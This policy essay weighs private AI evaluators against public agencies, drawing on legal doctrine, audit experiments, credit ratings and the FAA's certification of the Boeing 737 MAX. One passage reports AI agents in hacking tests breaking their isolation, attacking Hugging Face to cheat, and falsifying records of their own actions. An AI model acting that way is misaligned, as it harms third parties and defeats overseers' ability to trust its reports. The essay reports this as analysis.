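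Two days after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the FTC approved a rule that requires the Authority to get the FTC's permission before issuing a subpoena or bringing a civil enforcement suit. The Authority had never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction, according to the federal government's brief (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*). The Fifth Circuit still ruled against the enforcement provisions six months later. Drafters of an AI law should therefore put such a requirement in the statute, where the agency can't repeal it.

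The two appeals courts agree about rules but disagree about enforcement. The federal government has asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and the petitions were pending on September 8, 2026.

The doctrine limits grants of federal power, so it does not directly govern the schemes in California and Illinois. States still have to respect due process and their own constitutions. In the European Union, the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 restricts how much discretion EU institutions can hand to outside bodies. The British Parliament can give a private body regulatory powers by statute, and no court can strike the statute down for doing so.

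### What an AI body could do alone

A private body can publish a test for biological weapons knowledge and revise it every week without anyone's approval, as long as no law requires developers to pass it. Once developers must pass the test by law to sell a model, it works as a federal rule, so an agency has to approve it before it takes effect and should also have the power to change it.

The private body can probably also run audits, even compulsory ones, if it only reports its findings to an agency that decides what happens next. This is similar to the nonprofit's work for the FCC. But if a statute barred any model that failed the audit from the market, the auditor's judgment would block the release, even if the statute called it a finding. That judgment would need the same public review as an order.

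Forcing a developer to hand over records is more difficult, because an evaluator may need them before it can reach any finding. The Fifth Circuit listed searching for evidence among the "quintessentially executive functions". An evaluator could still ask for records, or make access a term of its contract with the developer. If the developer refused, it would be safest for the agency to issue the demand, which is roughly how the FTC now handles subpoenas in horse racing.

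Whether a private body can revoke a certificate on its own depends on whether the law requires the certificate. If it only reassures customers, the body can withdraw it as a magazine can withdraw a good review. If a developer cannot legally operate without it, revocation resembles Alpine's expulsion, and a full public review should come first. A market with several licensed verifiers falls in between, because a developer that loses one certificate may be able to get another. This makes a single verifier's decision less coercive but also less useful for stopping a dangerous model.

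*Alpine* doesn't fully settle who may block a release. An order blocking one model wouldn't close the developer's business, because it could still sell its older models. But a company that replaces its models every 75 days could lose much of a model's commercial life during a review, and a later ruling couldn't restore that time. In either case, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably require a public official to make the decision. The agency should issue any order to block a release, though the evaluator could recommend one.

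Thomas's plan already reserves large fines and suspensions of deployed models for the agency. It is more open to constitutional challenge on lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model, because the private organization would impose these and the agency would hear appeals. Thomas also wants most disputes to settle, with formal hearings only in rare cases. The Fifth Circuit saw early settlements as part of the problem because they kept cases away from the public agency.

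He would let the agency bring its own cases against developers because he expects exclusive private enforcement would be unconstitutional. That power may not satisfy the Fifth Circuit either, because an agency that can start a second case doesn't necessarily control the first. Letting the agency stop or take over any private investigation would address the objection more directly. The agency wouldn't have to approve every step, and with only a few frontier developers, it could probably follow every open investigation.

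### The supervision dilemma

The Cato Institute argues that these constitutional requirements could undermine the main reason for using private experts. If an agency supervises the experts loosely, they may exercise public power without enough public accountability, and courts may strike the scheme down. If it supervises them tightly, the scheme takes on the approvals, appeals and delays it was supposed to avoid.

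The dilemma is weaker than it looks for technical standards. Only binding tests need agency approval, and under *Consumers' Research* that approval doesn't have to be slow or in-depth. A statute allows the SEC up to eight months to review a FINRA rule, but Congress could give an AI agency five days. An official who understood a change to a test could approve it the same day.

Automatic approval after a missed deadline, which securities law allows, would be harder to defend. The Court relied on the fact that nothing took effect without the agency's "say-so", which an agency does not give by letting a deadline pass. The agency's power to change the test afterwards might be enough to make the arrangement constitutional, but the agency would be likely to miss five-day deadlines. It would be safer to require a named official to approve each binding change, with a quick procedure for simple ones.

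An agency that signs whatever it receives may satisfy the courts, but the public can't tell from its signature whether the test is any good. The constitutional minimum is low enough to allow quick technical updates, which also makes it too low to guarantee real supervision. Congress would have to require supervision separately, perhaps by having the agency repeat a sample of the tests.

Coercive decisions need closer review, which takes time. The federal government's brief in the horse racing case describes a case that is easy to review. If the Authority penalizes a jockey for striking a horse too often, an official can check the decision by watching the same video of the race. An AI agency could read the transcripts of an automated test almost as easily. But if the evidence came from biologists who had spent days working with a model, the agency would have to repeat the exercise or trust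 the evaluator's account of it.

Some of this delay comes from letting a private body decide first. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a newly released model helps users attack power stations. If the evaluator has the power to suspend the model, and a court treats suspension like Alpine's expulsion, the order can't take effect until the agency has fully reviewed it, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime. If the evaluator can only recommend a suspension, the agency could impose a temporary one the same day and hear the developer's objections afterward. Due process would still require a good reason for acting before a hearing, but the danger would presumably be one.

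Public control can speed up urgent decisions, but it also exposes them to politics. Thomas would therefore rely on a private board and restrict the agency's power to edit the organization's rules. The SEC has a similar power and rarely uses it.

The limits Thomas would put on the agency's edits to the organization's rules have to leave the agency in control. Requiring public comment, written reasons and judicial review seems safe, because the agency could still change any rule after following the procedure. Confining the agency's edits to subjects within the organization's remit should also be acceptable, since the organization couldn't make rules on other subjects. But a statute that let the organization regulate cybersecurity and kept the agency from editing those rules would recreate the flaw the Fifth Circuit found in the original horse racing law.

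The procedures would slow the agency down, and the rule it had already approved would remain in force until the agency finished. In the horse racing case, the government argued that a similar delay did not make the whole law invalid. For AI, slow rule changes might be tolerable if the agency could still suspend a dangerous model quickly under a separate power.

### Several bodies instead of one

Cato proposes to resolve the dilemma by dividing the work according to how coercive it is. Competing private institutions would do research, write standards, test models and run audits. A hybrid body might issue provisional certificates or recommend fixes under published government criteria. A federal agency would make coercive decisions, or at least review them before they took effect.

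Congress would set the deadlines for these reviews in advance and send disputes about exclusion from the market to one federal court. It would also decide whether a developer could release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. It might, for instance, let the developer serve only vetted customers until the agency ruled. This would reduce the harm from a mistaken block, though it would help little if the danger was theft of the model.

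Cato would also divide the work by subject. A private body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the thresholds and the minimum standard of testing, and would keep all the agencies informed about technical advances. The evaluators would audit one another's work, and published performance measures would show which were too lenient or too strict.

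Almost all of the constitutional benefit comes from leaving coercive power with the government. A small private regulator for biology that could expel a developer on its own authority would have the same legal problem as a large one that covered every subject. The division by subject has to be justified on practical grounds, such as the expertise of existing agencies.

Cato's division of oversight by domain would suit a model built for one purpose, which could avoid irrelevant standards. But frontier models are general-purpose. A model that can write software and advise on laboratory work would fall under at least two bodies, and their demands could conflict. A cybersecurity body might want defenders to have wide access to a model that a biology body wanted to restrict. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests for automated AI research or for attempts to undermine human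 control. Cato gives CAISI the questions that don't fit any one domain and expects these to be few, but they may include some of the most important ones for frontier developers.

Overlapping jurisdiction also brings back delay. If a release needed clearance from three bodies, and each independently finished on time in 80% of cases, all three would finish on time in only about half of cases (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). One coordinating agency could set a common deadline and resolve conflicts, but it would start to resemble the single regulator that Cato wants to avoid.

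Cato acknowledges the risk of forum shopping, in which a developer arranges to fall under the more lenient regulator. This is mainly a problem for specialized models near a boundary between fields, such as one that designs software for laboratory equipment. A developer of general models couldn't easily avoid any of the regulators, but it might choose among competing evaluators within each field. CAISI's minimum standard would limit how lenient those evaluators could become, as long as CAISI could tell when one fell short.

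### The claim that FINRA itself is unconstitutional

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets and limited government, thinks FINRA is unlawful no matter how closely the SEC supervises it. Its argument rests on the Appointments Clause, which requires the president to nominate federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, unless Congress provides a simpler procedure for less senior ones. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA exercises executive power although nobody has appointed its staff this way. "The presidency can't be privatized," he concludes, so neither FINRA nor an AI version of it can exist.

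The foundation has made this argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. A federal trial court rejected a similar claim in the Alpine case because it considered FINRA private and therefore outside the clause, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the question.

Even if the foundation's view prevailed, much private evaluation could probably continue. The clause covers people who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant federal authority. An evaluator hired by a developer to test a model and write a report does neither. A self-regulatory organization that writes binding rules and punishes developers is much more vulnerable to challenge.

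The objection also complicates the choice of a board. More government control over a private body makes it easier to show that the body is subordinate, but may also make the body look like part of the government. The Supreme Court has treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as governmental, partly because Congress created it and the government controls its board. If a court took the same view of an AI regulator, the regulator's leaders would probably need formal appointments.

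Keeping the government out of the board carries the opposite risk. A lawyer for the horse racing challengers stressed that the FTC can't appoint or remove the Authority's board and contrasted this with *Consumers' Research*, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review*. Thomas's board would be similarly independent, except that the agency could veto new members. The Sixth Circuit upheld the horse racing law even though the FTC can't appoint the board, so independence doesn't necessarily make the arrangement unconstitutional. The Court may also treat a body as private even when the government appoints its board, as with the nonprofit that works for the FCC.

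Moving penalties to a public agency may not end the litigation either. On November 10, 2026, the Supreme Court heard a case about temporary worker visas in which a company argued that an agency should have to go to court to enforce the law. The justices seemed divided over whether agencies can impose fines themselves, according to *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026). If the company wins, an AI agency might have to sue a developer to fine it. The agency might still be able to suspend a dangerous model without suing, because a suspension isn't a fine.

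## How selection, payment and lobbying pull evaluators toward the companies

An agency can have full legal control over a private evaluator that still gets its income, data or computing power from the companies it tests. California will designate its verifiers, for example, but developers will choose and pay them. An evaluator in that position may lose business if it reports that a client's model is dangerous.

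### When a false pass pays

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a client's model should fail. Let q be the chance that the client leaves if the evaluator fails the model, V the future fees that would go with it, p the chance that someone detects a false pass, and L the penalty if they do. The evaluator gains by passing the model when

q × V > p × L

In a hypothetical case, an honest report carries a 50% chance of losing a client who would have paid $6 million in future fees, so it costs the evaluator $3 million on average. A false pass with a 5% chance of detection and a $20 million penalty costs only $1 million on average. If the chance of detection rises to 20%, the false pass costs $4 million on average, more than the honest report. The two cost the same when the chance of detection is 15%.

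A regulator could raise the penalty instead, but with detection at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million. A small evaluator probably doesn't have that much, and a firm can't lose more than it owns. Assigning evaluators at random changes the other side of the inequality, because a client that can't choose its evaluator can't take its business elsewhere. That brings q close to zero, so even a small risk of detection makes a false pass unprofitable in expectation.

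Selection can favor lenient evaluators even if nobody lies. Honest evaluators can disagree about whether a test needs 30 trials or 300. If developers hire the ones who accept 30, most of the work will go to lenient evaluators who sincerely believe in their methods.

The incentive is worse in a market with only a few clients. If an evaluator's N clients all pay the same fees, and it would lose its license, and therefore every client, if caught, then L is N × V and a false pass is profitable when q is greater than p × N. If a client that fails has a 50% chance of leaving, an evaluator with 100 clients has reason to stay honest once the chance of detection exceeds 0.5%, while for an evaluator with five clients it must exceed 10%. The United States has only about five frontier laboratories, and each could easily find out how strictly an evaluator had treated the others.

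People may also be unusually unlikely to detect a false pass in AI. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might stay on sale for its whole commercial life without anyone using it that way, and the false pass might never be discovered.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this incentive comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

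Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system. For the rest, they chose each auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

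Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, often by placing the reading just under it. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under each system, so the result probably isn't due to better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

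The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Repeating some of the readings would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in business, and so would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. In the inequality, assignment lowered q and the repeat visits raised p.

How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of test. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, or rerun an automated AI test if the developer has kept the same version of the model. It is much harder to repeat a judgment about whether a model has given biologists too much help. The plants also had a reason to respond, because the regulator punished serious violations when it had evidence of them. More honest AI audits would have less effect if nobody could act on the results.

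The old system had also damaged the regulator's own work, because officials thought the audits were so unreliable that they reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued to have the audit requirement thrown out, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on the reports, but lost.

### Competition and large clients

Credit-rating agencies are a discouraging precedent for supporters of a market in AI verifiers, who expect competition to improve the verifiers. The agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a smaller rival, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

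Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to examine how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings rose by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. With more controls for each company's finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine.

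The ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safer investments, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency risks its future profits by being wrong, so it has less to lose once a rival has taken some of those profits. In the inequality, competition lowers L, and it may raise q because an unhappy client can switch to a rival.

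The study was observational, so Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked, and ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Shopping for lenient agencies doesn't explain the result either, because the older agencies rated nearly all corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid for a rating. These agencies became more generous even though borrowers could hardly avoid being rated by them. An AI developer that could choose among several licensed verifiers would have more leverage than those borrowers had.

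Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after another rival, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use those analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and the analysts find out fairly soon whether they were right. A verifier whom the developer pays to assess the risk of a rare catastrophe has neither advantage.

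Credit rating agencies seem to give better treatment to clients who bring them a lot of business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* examined American mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans sold to investors. Those from large issuers lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers, and the gap was concentrated in securities sold between 2004 and 2006. Efing and Hau (2013), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, found that agencies in Europe gave better ratings to issuers who brought them more business, especially when the underlying loans were poor.

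Investors in the American market apparently noticed the leniency, since they demanded higher returns on the large issuers' securities. The public can't protect itself from a leniently tested AI model in this way. And because there are so few frontier developers, almost every client of an AI evaluator is a large one.

### Inspections that rely on the manufacturer's records

An evaluator can also miss a danger because its job is too narrow. In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies check many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed one of them, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, to audit its production of breast implants. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP was filling many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel.

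French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after doctors noticed that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them, according to DW.

PIP's purchasing records showed that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. It still overturned part of the ruling against TÜV, because the lower court had blamed the auditors for the whole period from 2001, and the fraud began later.

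The auditors, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records unless there was evidence of a problem, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished products. It also points out that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

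None of this proves that TÜV ignored the clue to keep a client. The case is better evidence that p, the chance of detection, stays low when auditors announce their visits and mainly read what the manufacturer gives them. The European Commission responded in 2013 with measures including unannounced inspections, sample checks and conflict-of-interest rules, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. An AI auditor who saw only a predefined set of documents, as in the first stage of Google's plan, would be in much the same position as TÜV before 2013.

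### Dependence without a fee

METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But its investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much an evaluator can still depend on a company.

In July, OpenAI tested AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for information that would help them cheat on the exercises.

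*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives METR's account of the investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them free computing credits, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. They needed the credits to analyze more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of which were millions of words long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

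OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine. It set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, which excluded a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. Under the agreement, the investigators couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans for preventing another incident. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't retrieve it themselves.

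OpenAI gave the investigators more access when they asked for it. It had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them another 1,196 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

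TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company." Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI to do the reading. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. But they published findings that OpenAI can't have welcomed. For example, agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

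Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this worry affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In this case, V in the inequality would be the value of future access, and q the chance that a developer stops inviting METR in.

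OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could publish. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. METR could still tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, as it could in its work for Anthropic.

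Dependence on companies for computing power is the easiest kind to fix. The British government's latest £120 million for AISI would cover the computing bill for about 400 investigations of this size, but no grant could have bought the agents' records, which only OpenAI had. METR uses so many donated credits that when attackers stole one of its keys and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, it found the activity hard to tell apart from its normal research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

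An evaluator can respond to poor access by giving the developer a worse score. Buck points out that if a developer has good security but won't describe it, a low score is wrong, and the company's employees may stop taking the evaluator seriously. This happened when the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down for disclosing little about its security. If the evaluator bases the score on its best guess instead, developers with something to hide have a reason to disclose nothing.

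Buck adds that Redwood depends less than METR does on official relationships with developers, so it could survive if developers shut it out. That protects its independence, but outsiders can't analyze data that developers don't share with them. For an investigation like this one, a legal right to the records would be better than either a friendly or a distant relationship with the developer.

### Influence over the rules

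Companies also help write the laws that determine how much an evaluator can lose. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the evaluators could certify themselves, with no license and no standards to meet.

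Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." This is close to what happened in Gujarat, even though auditors there needed a certificate from the regulator. Self-certification would lower L in the inequality because an evaluator would have no license to lose. It would probably also lower p, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so it would be difficult to show that a pass was false.

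Blocking a model would also be difficult. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

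The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

There is a reasonable case for some of this, because a hearing before a judge would protect any developer from an order like the one against Fable 5. Hashim accepts that the company was reacting to a "capricious executive branch", and credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research. But a law could give developers that hearing and still license evaluators rather than let them certify themselves.

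Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. The public could object to this draft only because someone leaked it.

A month earlier, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, had asked Senate leaders for nearly the opposite. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they urged Congress to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws.

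Public standards would stop developers from choosing the level of risk themselves, but they wouldn't by themselves make auditors report honestly. Gujarat's pollution limits were public and legally binding, but auditors still reported false passes. The letter calls for independent audits without specifying who should choose or pay the auditors.

### Pooled fees, random assignment and re-checks

Gujarat's reforms suggest a way to fill that gap. Developers could pay into a common fund, from which an agency would pay evaluators at a fixed rate. Thomas's levy on computing power would do something similar. A common fund stops a developer from rewarding or punishing a particular evaluator, but the industry can still lobby to keep the rate low, and cheap audits tend to be poor. The Gujarat experiment didn't test that risk, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

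A fixed fee also pays a careless evaluator as much as a thorough one, so someone has to check the work. Paying for accuracy, as the researchers did in the second year, requires a reliable way to measure it.

Random assignment is harder with AI models than with textile plants. Few evaluators can test for biological weapons or scheming, so an agency would have to choose at random from a short list for each subject, perhaps only two or three names. Evaluators also learn a lot from working with the same company. Even in the OpenAI investigation, it took three visits to get most of the relevant data. An agency could balance these concerns by assigning an evaluator for a fixed term, say two years, during which the developer couldn't dismiss it.

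This would bring q close to zero for fees but not for other things the evaluator might want. Its staff could still hope for jobs at the developer, and the developer could still be slow to provide data unless the law compelled it. Random assignment also removes a reward for inventing better tests, and that reward is one of Hadfield's main reasons for wanting a market. The agency could give more assignments to the best evaluators if it could identify them.

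Re-checks directly raise the chance of detecting a false pass. In the illustrative example, that chance had to exceed 15%. If the agency repeated 20% of evaluations, as in Gujarat, and had no other way to detect false passes, the re-checks would have to expose more than three-quarters of the false passes they examined. If they exposed only half, the agency would have to repeat more than 30% of evaluations.

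Because there are few developers, an agency might be able to repeat the most important tests in every major evaluation. Five companies that each released five models a year would generate only 25 such evaluations. But a second team using the same tests would probably miss the same dangers. It would do better with its own methods, though it would then be harder to tell whether a disagreement meant that the first team had been lenient or that the two teams had measured different things. The developer would also have to provide access a second time and keep the model available in the form the first team tested.

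### Mandatory insurance

Another option is to make assessors pay for their own mistakes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the plans for licensed verifiers have a basic flaw, because developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger could lose its own capital, even if no regulator noticed the mistake.

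LawAI, the think tank where Bullock works, argues that insurers already act as private regulators in other industries. An insurer that reduces its customers' risks can charge lower premiums and attract more business, and it saves money when customers make fewer claims. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving. An AI insurer would probably still need specialists to test models, but they would work for a company that loses money if a dangerous model passes.

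Insurers compete for customers too, and one could win business by charging too little to cover a disaster that probably won't happen for years. They may also know too little to set a sensible price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how they govern those models or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers didn't develop a way to verify customers' security. A law could require developers to open their records to insurers, but it could also give independent evaluators the same access.

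Some insurers may not want to insure AI at all. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, developers couldn't legally release their models, and legislators would come under heavy pressure to lower the required coverage.

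The amount matters because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer with a $1 billion limit loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference. Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself insure the largest disasters, require developers to participate, and set each developer's price according to its risk. The government could then reward safer developers directly, but its officials would have to judge the risk well enough to set the price. Trout also acknowledges that the financial incentive disappears for existential risks, because a government couldn't pay for those either.

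## How a supervising agency loses the ability to judge technical work

To re-check evaluators' tests or price government insurance, an agency needs officials who can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one. It can lose this ability even if no one decides to remove those officials, because people need to keep running tests to stay good at testing.

### From running tests to reading reports

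Suppose an agency employs 30 people who test AI models, and Congress then gives the testing to licensed verifiers. The 30 testers now review the verifiers' reports. They do this well at first, because they know from experience how a test can go wrong. According to IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to expand CAISI, a tester has to experiment, for example, to find the software setup that brings out a model's best performance, and has to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it failed only because a question was flawed.

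Some of the 30 then leave, perhaps because they joined the government to attack frontier models and don't want to read about other people's attacks instead. If 20% leave each year, about half remain after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and none of the replacements has tested a model for the agency. Those who remain learned their skills on models that are obsolete by then.

A verifier might report that a model failed a hacking task in all 300 trials. An experienced tester would ask which tools the model had, and whether it attempted the task or refused. An official without that experience can confirm that the verifier ran 300 trials, completed every section of the form and declared its conflicts of interest, but a careless verifier can pass all of these checks. Once the agency no longer employs anyone who can do the testing, it can't tell which verifiers should lose their licenses, and it can't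 easily take the testing back. It may well delegate even more, because only the verifiers seem to understand the work.

All this can happen even if every official and every verifier is honest, so rules on conflicts of interest won't prevent it.

### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new American airliner before airlines can fly it. The law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the company pays them. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A manufacturer's engineers know its products best, and the FAA has relied on them more as airplanes have become more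 complex.

In 2005 the FAA created its current delegation system, Organization Designation Authorization, which authorizes a whole unit inside a company and covers more tasks than earlier arrangements did. The FAA intended to delegate low-risk, well-understood work so that its engineers could concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety.

The FAA and Boeing divided the certification of the 737 MAX into 93 plans. The FAA at first delegated 35 of them (38%) and kept 58, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by an expert panel that the Transportation Secretary appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. The panel explains that the FAA delegated more as it grew more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal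 audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The delegated work included the flight control plans that covered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software relied on a single sensor and could push the airplane's nose down without any action by the pilots. It was new and critical to safety, so it was the kind of design the FAA had not meant to delegate.

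### What investigators found

A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (AIN, 2021) reports that Boeing had changed the software during development without submitting certification documents about the changes. The FAA didn't focus on MCAS because it relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA needed information to decide sensibly what to delegate, but it had left Boeing to select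 that information.

The House Committee's Democratic staff found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a safety concern but didn't tell the agency, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had experienced "undue pressure". In a 2020 survey, 54% of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that the agency didn't delegate appropriately.

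The MAX case fits some steps of the mechanism better than others. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, and the inspector general found that its engineers struggled to combine certification work with oversight. This is good evidence that officials had stopped seeing important results for themselves. There is less evidence that delegation drove skilled engineers out of the agency. The FAA still had specialists who objected to parts of Boeing's designs, including the MAX's rudder cables, but House investigators found that senior FAA managers had overruled them. That failure looks more like capture than a loss of expertise, and hiring more engineers wouldn't have fixed it.

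### The safety record

The best argument for delegation is that American aviation became much safer while the FAA was relying on it. The Special Committee reports that airline fatalities fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. It also asked a wide range of experts whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new airplane would have made it safer, and they consistently said no.

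These figures need some care because two major crashes made 1996 an unusually bad year, and better pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to the improvement. The American rate excludes both MAX crashes, which happened in fiscal 2019, because they involved foreign airlines. With about a billion passengers a year, adding their 346 deaths would have raised the 2019 rate from 0.6 to about 35. The experts' answer is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a new certificate would have gone through the same system of delegation.

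It is still hard to argue from the record that delegation is inherently unsafe. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA approved more than 10,000 parts and issued more than 4,000 certificates for modifications to aircraft. Without the manufacturers' engineers, it would have needed a much larger staff or had a much longer queue.

### What the FAA took back, and what it returned

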